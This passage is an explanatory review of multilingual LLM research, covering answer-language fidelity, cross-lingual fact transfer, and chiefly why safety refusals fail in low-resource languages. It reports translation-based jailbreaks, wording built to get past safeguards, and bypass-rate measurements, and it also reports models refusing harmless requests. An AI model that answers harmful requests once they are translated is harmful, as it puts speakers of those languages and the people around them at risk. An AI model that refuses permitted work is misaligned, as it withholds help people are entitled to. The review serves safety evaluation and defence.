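In a test of whether models answer in the language the user wants, Meta's Llama 3 passed 46.0% of the time when users wrote in that language. It passed 31% of the time in German and never in Korean. Llama 3.1 passed 99.0% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. When the instructions were in English and asked for an answer in another language, Llama 3.1 passed 81.4% of the time and GPT-4o 92.4%. The test included no low-resource languages, and it cut off each response after 100 tokens, which left little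 room for a model to drift into another language.

In low-resource languages, models can also make a different kind of error by writing in a related language. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. In two further conditions, the models translated the Kazakh or Mongolian question into English before answering. A judge model graded all 2,000 answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness, and gave no marks for fluency to answers in the wrong language. The table shows the scores for answers given without translating first.

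| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five English-centred models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2% | 79.2% | 75.3% |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3% | 15.7% | 4.7% |
| All eight | 90.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% |

On average, the models scored 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Without Aya Expanse, which often wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh and produced garbled Mongolian, the gaps would be about 6 and 8 points. Kazakh and Kyrgyz are closely related Turkic languages that both use Cyrillic, but Aya's answers lacked the letters found only in Kazakh.

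Cohere, the developer of Aya Expanse, lists 23 supported languages for the model, and neither Kazakh nor Mongolian is among them. Beibitkhan describes it as built for more than 100 languages, which is true of an earlier Aya model. The result is therefore more a warning about using a model outside its supported languages than evidence that multilingual training fails.

### Known in one language, missing in another

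A model may answer in the right language but leave out a fact it would have given in another language. Comparing accuracy between languages isn't enough to show this, because the model may not know the fact in any language, or may have learned it separately in several.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tested models on facts they had probably read in only one language, taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in one of 12 languages but not in the other 11. One German article is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The team asked models in all 12 languages who dubs Pitt in German films, without giving them the article. A model that answers correctly in German but not in Korean knows the fact but has failed to transfer it, while a model that fails in German probably doesn't know the fact.

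The team calculated two scores:

overall = answers correct in both the original and the tested language / all questions

transfer = answers correct in both languages / questions answered correctly in the original language

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the first by the second shows that it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their original language. Out of 100 questions, it failed about 36 in the original language and another 22 only when they were asked in a different language. GPT-4o had a similar transfer score, 67.0%, while four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had transfer scores between 17% and 40%.

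These scores are far higher than the 5.9% or less that Gaber and colleagues found with invented facts. The models here were larger, and Wikipedia facts are probably repeated more often than the invented ones. Some of the Wikipedia facts may also have appeared on the web in other languages, which would make transfer look better than it is.

Transfer worked best between languages with the same script. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in multiple-choice tests, where Indonesian shared more correct answers with European languages than with Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Names may partly explain this, since "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German and Indonesian but not in Japanese.

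Hints helped Gemini 2.0 Flash recall facts it had missed. Telling it which language a fact came from raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%, and adding the article's title raised it to 75.8%. With the article itself, it scored 96.0%, so it rarely failed because it misunderstood the question.

Training on many facts in several languages at once has had mixed results. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method gave the most correct answers, while another made answers most consistent between languages, but its gains did not carry over to freely written answers.

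A model may also accept a false statement in one language and reject it in another. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models true statements and altered, false versions of them in eight languages. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean, more than in English. But it rejected only 25% of the false Korean statements made by replacing the subject with a random one, compared with 70% in English. It apparently called most Korean statements true regardless of their content. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 did not show this weakness in Korean or Japanese.

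### When two sources disagree

Giving a model documents to read solves much of the transfer problem, but not when the documents conflict. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They used only facts from after each model's training data ended, and only questions the model could not answer without the articles.

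When a fact appeared only in the non-English article, five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found it about equally often whether the question was in English or in the article's language. Three small open models scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

The researchers then added a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date, to the English article. All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 55.7 points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. The pattern remained when the researchers swapped the two versions between the articles. Two people could ask the same question in different languages about the same pair of documents and get different dates. Ki and colleagues argue that if nothing shows which version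 is right, the model should tell both people that the sources disagree.

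## How often do models answer harmful requests in other languages?

Some models answer more harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, while others answer more in English. Researchers measure this with the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the jailbreak or attack success rate. The rate depends heavily on how researchers translate the requests and grade the answers.

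In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated English requests into low-resource languages and raised GPT-4's unsafe-response rate from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Deng and colleagues, in a study first released the same year, found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues.

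### Sixteen models in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, which consists of 315 requests in English and their translations into nine other languages, some with plenty of text and some with little. The 16 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most of them ran at four settings for how randomly they choose words, which made 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language:

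61 × 315 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1.9 million answers

Repeating each request matters because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time. The models' answers varied more in low-resource languages, so testing each request only once is least reliable there.

GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (full instructions for doing harm), and grades of 4 and 5 counted as safe. The table shows the lowest and highest unsafe-response rates among each family's configurations, over all ten languages.

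| Model family | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% |

Most of these were their companies' smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the newest came out in late 2025. The rates may differ for the strongest current models.

### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

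An unsafe-response rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be weak in general or weak in that language, or the request may be a difficult one. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which examiners use to tell an able student from an easy exam. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

*P*(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

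The table explains the symbols and gives invented values for one model and one request in English and in two other languages, A and B.

| Symbol | Meaning | English | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's general robustness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| δ | the model's extra robustness in this language | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| β | how hard the request is to handle safely | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| γ | how hard the language is for models in general | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
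| τ | extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| α | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In English, the part inside σ is 2 × [1.0 − (−0.5)] = 3, which gives a 95% chance of a safe answer. In language A, it is 2 × [0.7 − (−0.3)] = 2, which lowers the chance to 88%. In language B, it is 2 × [0.7 − 0.7] = 0, which lowers it to 50%. The loss in A would affect every request, and more safety training in that language might reduce it. Most of the loss in B is specific to one request, which might just be badly translated.

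In seven of the nine languages other than English, 17% to 27% of the requests were harder than the language's general difficulty would explain. In the other two, which had the least text, the figures were 34% and 44%. Large gaps were more common for concrete crimes, such as theft, than for abstract harms, such as discrimination. But the language and the type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, and most of the variation was specific to individual requests.

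Different values in the formula can fit the same answers equally well. If γ rises by 0.5 and every τ in that language falls by 0.5, no prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that models treated most alike across languages and assumed that these had almost no gap and that most of the other gaps were small. In simulations with realistic gaps, between 2.5% and 27% of the requests chosen this way did have a gap, depending on how common gaps were.

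γ and δ have the same trade-off, because making a language harder for all models is equivalent to making every model weaker in it. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing models within a language than for determining whether the models or the language caused an overall loss.

The formula can predict answers that were not used to fit it. When a random fifth of the data was hidden, it ranked a safe case above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple table of how often models handled each request safely in each language. When an entire language was hidden, the table was useless because it had no data for that language, but the formula still ranked the cases correctly 87.5% of the time. When an entire family of models was hidden, however, the table did slightly better than the formula.

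### Models that are least safe in English

The unsafe-response rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models were often least safe in a low-resource language.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, far more than the six or so expected if the languages ranked at random. But configurations of the same model behave much alike, so this is weaker evidence than 61 independent results would be. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English.

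The difference was largest for Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% to 15.4% of the time in three low-resource languages. Grok models that did not reason before answering had a rate of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in their safest language. The rates were much lower for those that did reason, at 10.0% and 6.8%. Grok's high rates in English made it the least safe language on average across all the models, although most configurations were less safe in at least one other language.

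A model might seem safe in a low-resource language only because it doesn't understand the request. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, such as a request for a translation. It found them in 2.2% of the answers in the three low-resource languages. Leaving out these answers, along with blocked and invalid ones, changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one point, and English remained 6 to 10 points less safe. The check could miss less obvious failures, though, such as a refusal from a model that recognised one alarming word but didn't understand the rest of the request.

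Zhang and colleagues also ran a single round of XSafety, a test with different requests and six new languages. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as confirmation, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. The pattern therefore depends on the choice of requests as well as the model's family.

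The researchers don't know why some models are less safe in English. In the 300 pairs of answers they read, the English answer typically complied and the one in a low-resource language refused, so the difference isn't only that English answers are more detailed. They suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety.

### Requests that were safe in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and measured something different:

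bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in translation / requests safe in English

The average bypass rate was between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model. This result and the finding that many models are least safe in English can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The table shows two imaginary models that each receive 100 requests in English and in one other language.

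| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in both languages | 20 | 0 |
| Unsafe only in English | 20 | 0 |
| Unsafe only in translation | 20 | 20 |
| Safe in both languages | 40 | 80 |
| Unsafe-response rate in English | 40% | 0% |
| Unsafe-response rate in translation | 40% | 20% |
| Bypass rate | 20/60 = 33% | 20/100 = 20% |

Model 1 is equally safe in both languages, and Model 2 is 20 points less safe in translation than in English. Yet Model 1 has the higher bypass rate, because the measure leaves out requests that get unsafe answers only in English. A model could even be least safe in English and still have a high bypass rate.

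The bypass rate helps a developer who has tested a model only in English see how far the result holds in other languages. It also leaves out failures unrelated to translation. But it doesn't show whether people who write in other languages get more harmful answers overall than people who write in English.

Chance can also produce a bypass. A model that gives an unsafe answer to 30% of requests at random, whatever the language, would have a bypass rate of 30%. Asking each question twice in English would show how much of the rate is due to chance.

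Bypass rates are a poor way to rank models. Migone calculated them from the same answers in three ways that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. One difficulty is that the rate covers only the requests a model refused in English, which differ between models. A cautious model refuses nearly all of them, while a permissive one refuses fewer, probably the most plainly harmful.

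Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what seems to be the same set of answers. Commercial machine translation produced the requests in the 78 languages, people checked a sample, and an automated grader marked more than 210,000 answers. That is about 270 requests per language for each model. Welo Data promoted the research with Migone as its speaker. The company sells multilingual safety testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

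### When the translation is wrong

Even careful translations can contain errors that distort a test's results. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's translated requests, across three languages. The checkers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, or 11% in total. MultiJail's creators had said that native speakers did the translations. In one language, a request about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up, and more than half of the answers to it were counted as unsafe.

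Translation mistakes matter most for individual requests. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. The English originals also had a problem, because a model gets credit for safety even when it refuses a harmless request. GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 requests to be harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to protect a credit card from criminals.

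Translation is a greater problem in Migone's test, which includes far more languages with little text. Bypass rates were highest in largely the same language families across models, but that may be because machine translation fails most often in those families. The differences between models within this pattern remained after every correction Migone tried.

### Answers that make no sense

In low-resource languages, a model may neither refuse a request nor answer it. GPT-4 gave a relevant response to only about 80% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones, according to *The Language Barrier* (2024). A test has to decide what to do with the rest. Suppose that 8 of 100 answers are clearly harmful and another 20 are incoherent. The unsafe-response rate is

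- 8% if incoherent answers count as safe
- 8/80 = 10% if the test leaves them out
- 28% if they count as unsafe

A low rate of unsafe responses can be misleading, because the model may not have understood the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Aya 101, an older multilingual model, had an unsafe-response rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English. But its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%, so it was probably too confused to be harmful. Similarly, in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), AfriqueQwen complied with harmful requests most noticeably in English, but all four models covered became much less coherent in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues' test included a check for incomprehension, so its results for Grok are better evidence that a model can actually be less safe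 in English.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, had to drop a category of requests that tested whether a small Llama 3.1 model would reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, because the model did so in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across five other languages. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats the 375 answers as independent even though they respond to the same 75 requests. A machine translated all the requests and a small judge model graded the answers, without any check by native speakers. Gaikwad regards the result only as proof that a gap exists.

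The 9.3% and 79% figures are not comparable, because they come from different models, requests and graders, and the 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of several low-resource languages. The difference between them therefore doesn't support Gaikwad's suggestion that the gap has shrunk since 2023.

### When the judge model is wrong

Small errors by a judge model matter a great deal when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose that 3% of a model's answers are unsafe in every language and the judge model catches all of them, but also marks 2% of the safe answers in English and 6% of those in another language as unsafe. The measured rates would be

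English: 3% + 0.02 × 97% ≈ 4.9%

the other language: 3% + 0.06 × 97% ≈ 8.8%

The model would seem almost twice as unsafe in the other language, although it was equally safe in both.

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's grading by having two team members grade 300 answers. One agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe in 93% of cases, and the other in 97%. Native speakers helped in only three of the languages, and the team relied on Google Translate for the others. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 9.7% of GPT-4o mini's answers unsafe, while GPT-5.2 rated 6.6% of the same answers unsafe. That difference is larger than many of the differences between models, so the ranking of models with low unsafe-response rates is uncertain. The gap between Grok and DeepSeek is much larger, so the graders' disagreement doesn't call it into question.

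Judge models did worse in another test, for which government AI institutes and offices from several countries, led by Singapore's, translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The judge models' verdicts differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

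Rates for the same model also differ widely between tests, because they depend on the requests and the grader. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers to at most 6.6% of requests over ten languages, but *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports a rate of 18% for it in English alone.

### Translated requests and local ones

Translated requests, like translated exam questions, allow a fair comparison between languages but cover only what someone thought of in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which one of OpenAI's open models described toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people, which a translated test would probably have missed. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and concluded that they often miss variation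 within languages and harms specific to a culture.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of language from that of local content. Experts wrote requests about national security and public safety, and native Korean speakers then produced four versions of 670 of them, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (the United States or South Korea). A Korean version set in South Korea names Korean institutions and places, so it reads like something a person there might ask. Another 565 requests had no local content, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

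Instead of marking each answer safe or unsafe, judge models checked it against a list of up to seven harmful details written for that request, each with a weight from 1 to 3 for its severity:

score = 100 × total weight of harmful details in the answer / total weight of all details on the list

If the details on a list have weights of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, an answer containing one of weight 1 and one of weight 3 scores 100 × 4/12 ≈ 33. A refusal scores 0.

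The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several developed in South Korea. They gave less harmful content in Korean than in English, the opposite of what the team had expected. In some models, setting the request in South Korea reduced this difference. A test that only translated the requests would have made those models look safer for Korean users than they are.

Part of the difference also came from wording in many of the requests that was designed to get past a model's safeguards. When Lee and colleagues removed this wording, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models became less safe in Korean. The manipulative wording apparently works less well in Korean, so results from requests that contain it are weak evidence of how well a model protects people who ask plainly. An earlier study, CAGE, found that requests adapted to Korean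 culture drew more harmful answers than direct translations did. It covered a broader range of harms and used requests written by a language model.

*IndicSafe* (2026) tests ten models in 12 South Asian languages, using only requests based on local culture. Of the 60,000 answers, 18.7% were unsafe, and one Qwen model's rate was close to 50%. As with INCLUDE's regional exams, these figures can't show how much of the problem comes from the language itself.

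### Refusing harmless requests

A model could score perfectly on all these tests by refusing everything. Some tests therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models in English and 11 other languages. In one test, Llama 3.1's refusal rate for unsafe requests was 97.5% in English but as low as 69.5% in another language. Qwen 2.5 refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single combined score would hide that Llama became less safe outside English while Qwen became less useful.

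A model can give few unsafe responses because it refuses too many requests in general. In the languages that *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered almost no harmful requests, but it also refused many harmless ones in every language, including English.

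## Why do refusals fail more often in some languages?

Small open models often fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages, even when their activations distinguish those requests from harmless ones. In these cases, the signal of harm seems too weak to trigger a refusal. Researchers disagree about how widely this explanation applies, especially in languages with very little text, where the signal may be missing.

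There are four main explanations, and each predicts a different result.

| Explanation | What tests should find |
|---|---|
| The model does not understand the request | It cannot state what the request asks for |
| It understands the request but does not register the harm | Its activations are alike for harmful and harmless requests |
| It registers the harm but does not act on it | Its activations differ, but it answers anyway |
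| Safety training covered too little of the language | It refuses more reliably in languages the training included |

Poor coverage in safety training could cause any of the other three problems, so more than one explanation can be true at once. To tell which ones apply, researchers have to test what the model understood and examine its activations, as well as count unsafe answers. The counts alone are not enough, even when an item-response formula separates the effect of a weak model from the effect of a difficult language.

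### Refusal rates by resource level

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, mid-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
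| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

The models refused only about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages they therefore made more mistakes of both kinds.

The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, counted garbled and irrelevant answers as failures to refuse, so a refusal rate of 43.9% does not mean that the other 56.1% of answers were harmful. The measured rate for an individual language can also depend on the judge. Llama refused 50.5% of harmful requests in Korean according to GPT-4o-mini, but 95.6% according to PolyGuard, a model built to classify unsafe text. The drop in low-resource languages is more certain, because a third judge, which covered four of the six low-resource languages, changed each model's average there by less than four points.

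### Does the model understand the request?

Small models often do not understand harmful requests in some languages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to state in English the goal of harmful requests in several languages. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave the right goal for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. Larger open models and commercial ones did much better, at 60.1% to 94.7%.

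However, misunderstanding tends to make an answer less harmful. In the main experiment, each request included the address of a web page that would help with the harmful task, and the model could choose whether to open it. When the small models opened the page, 64.3% of their answers were harmful in English and 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. They refused about a quarter of the time in both, but the share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in the other languages. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the drop in harmful answers came only from requests the models had not understood.

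The commercial models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, understood most requests but were still less safe outside English. They opened the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 70.9% in the four lower-resource languages. When they opened it, 46.5% of their answers were harmful in English and 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. The share was even higher, at 67.2%, in Chinese and Hindi, which these models know well.

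Misunderstanding can therefore explain many of small models' failures to refuse, but not why a model gives a competent harmful answer. The figures for the four lower-resource languages are less certain than those for Chinese and Hindi, because no native speakers checked the grading.

### Does the model register the harm?

Aziz and colleagues measured this with a harmfulness score, which they calculated from the activations at the last token of the prompt:

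*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for request *x* after one of the middle layers, and *v* is a direction that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. The team found *v* using requests in all ten high-resource languages, including English. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and rescaled the result to length 1.

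Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that *v* was (0.6, 0.8). A harmful English request with activations (4, 7) would score

0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8

If the request's translation into a low-resource language had activations (4, 2), it would score only 4. The table gives invented scores for six requests in each language.

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
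|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Low-resource language | 3, 3.5, 4 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

A threshold of 4.5 separates all the harmful English requests from the harmless ones. In the low-resource language, all six requests score below 4.5, so a model that refused only above that threshold would answer the three harmful ones. A threshold of 2 would still separate the two groups in that language.

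The real scores overlapped more but showed the same pattern. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and even the worst result was far better than guessing. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A real model has no single fixed threshold, but when the team strengthened the activations along *v*, the model refused many of the harmful requests it had failed to refuse before, although low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

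This challenges an earlier account by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They tested the same three models in 14 languages and attributed missing refusals to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are more distinct. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Poor separation therefore cannot explain why Llama failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but only 3.5% in German.

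A request may get a high harmfulness score without the model understanding why it is harmful. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety tests and their harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. A word such as "bomb" might raise the score even if the model could not follow the rest of the sentence. That would explain how small models' scores can be informative in Swahili even though models of similar size could state the goal of fewer than half of the Swahili requests.

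### Resetting the threshold

If the harmfulness signal is present but too weak, a few examples should be enough to correct for it. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from high-resource languages, using ten related directions instead of one. They then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language and reset the threshold. The classifier judged each request before the model answered. If it judged the request harmful, the method strengthened the harmfulness signal. Otherwise, the method weakened the signal. Neither adjustment changed the model's weights.

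The team measured success by

selectivity = % of harmful requests refused − % of harmless requests refused

A model that refused everything would score 0. The table shows averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also adjust activations, and they received the same training data.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
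|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Reset threshold | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST was no more selective than the unmodified models. AdaSteer was much less selective because it made the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests. The new method improved selectivity by about 20 points without lowering accuracy on Global MMLU in the four languages tested.

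The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 when the threshold was set only on high-resource languages, but rose to 41.5 with the 64 extra examples. Gemma and Qwen got most of their improvement from high-resource data alone.

The method also worked on harmful requests about Indonesian society, many of them written by local experts, in Indonesian and three regional languages. Refusal rates rose from 6–16%, depending on the model, to 60–89%. This part of the test included no harmless requests, so it does not show how many of those the models would have refused.

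The models still did not refuse a third of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages, though for different reasons. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were requests the classifier had mislabeled as harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests the classifier had labeled harmful, but Qwen did not refuse them even with a stronger signal. Llama's failures were split evenly between the two types.

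In Amharic, the clearest case, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen as harmful, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Some of its other answers may have been nonsense. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that native speakers found severely corrupted script in Qwen 2.5's Amharic answers, and the judge model would have counted such answers as failures to refuse.

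### Do all languages share one refusal mechanism?

The threshold repair works only if a direction learned from high-resource languages also works in other languages. Wang and colleagues had argued that it does. They computed a refusal direction for each language, in much the same way as *v*, and found that the directions were roughly parallel. Experiments that suppress refusal also suggest that many languages share at least part of the mechanism. When the team strengthened the English direction in Gemma, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

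Yoruba was the only low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the study with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | With the English direction strengthened | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
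| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |

Belarusian behaved much like English, and its refusal direction pointed the same way. This may be because it is closely related to Russian, which has far more text. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one in layer 30, where Ivanova made the main comparison, but it lined up better in layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction matched the English one best in layers 20 to 25. A study that looks at a single layer could therefore miss a signal in other layers.

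*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives a more pessimistic picture. It covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with translations that native speakers corrected. For each language, *r* is the average activations for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The share of the English signal that another language retains is

(*r*(English) · *r*(other language)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

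A share of 100% means that harmful and harmless requests in a language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. The table gives the shares in layer 16.

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |

The only strong result is for Swahili in Llama. Rewriting the requests to fit local culture changed the shares by at most about three percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references are not the main cause. The tokenizer may contribute, because it splits Amharic into so many pieces that the activations at the last token may represent the request poorly.

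*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a stricter test of whether models' activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its 385 pairs of requests differed only in the harmful phrase, so a classifier could not rely on general differences in topic or style. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse in 18 languages. The classifiers could usually tell the two kinds of request apart in better-resourced languages and in a middle group of Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The models still answered many harmful requests in the middle group. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than guessing in the later layers.

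### Which results conflict

Ivanova's results are mostly compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who claimed that refusal directions are universal among languages in which a model already refuses reliably. Qwen does not refuse reliably in Bashkir or Tajik, so the claim does not cover them. The claim is also partly circular, because it is limited to languages in which refusal already works well. However, Ivanova's results are evidence against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a language's resource level makes no difference.

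Twi and Hausa retain little of the English signal, but this does not contradict Aziz and colleagues, who did not test those languages. Even 5% of that signal could separate harmful from harmless requests if the scores within each group varied very little.

Results for Swahili and Amharic in Qwen 2.5 conflict. A negative share means harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, but Aziz and colleagues found that they usually scored higher. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain this, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 for Qwen. However, they used different requests, uncorrected machine translations, and a direction from ten languages instead of one. Applying both measures to the same requests would show which of these differences matters.

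A second real conflict concerns Yoruba. In two of the same models, Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal, while Ifebi and colleagues found almost none in the later layers. The signal may fade after the middle layers. It may also have come largely from differences in topic, which the matched pairs remove. In that case, Llama and Qwen would not really be detecting harm in Yoruba, and resetting a threshold would not fully solve the problem.

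Ifebi and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions differ from the English one by 40 to 65 degrees, even in languages such as Spanish and German. This seems to contradict the nearly parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found, but Ifebi and colleagues took theirs from the weights of trained classifiers instead of from average activations. Many different sets of weights can classify a few hundred requests equally well, so large angles between them are weaker evidence that models use separate mechanisms for different languages.

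Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the same three models as Aziz and colleagues. It covered eight languages, none of them in the lowest group. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the features that predicted safe or harmful answers pointed in similar directions to the features that identified the language, and changing the safety features sometimes also changed the language of the answer. In Gemma, the two kinds of features were largely separate. Gemma also refused most reliably in low-resource languages, which would fit if its safety signal depended less on the language. With only three models, though, this could be a coincidence.

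### Did safety training leave the language out?

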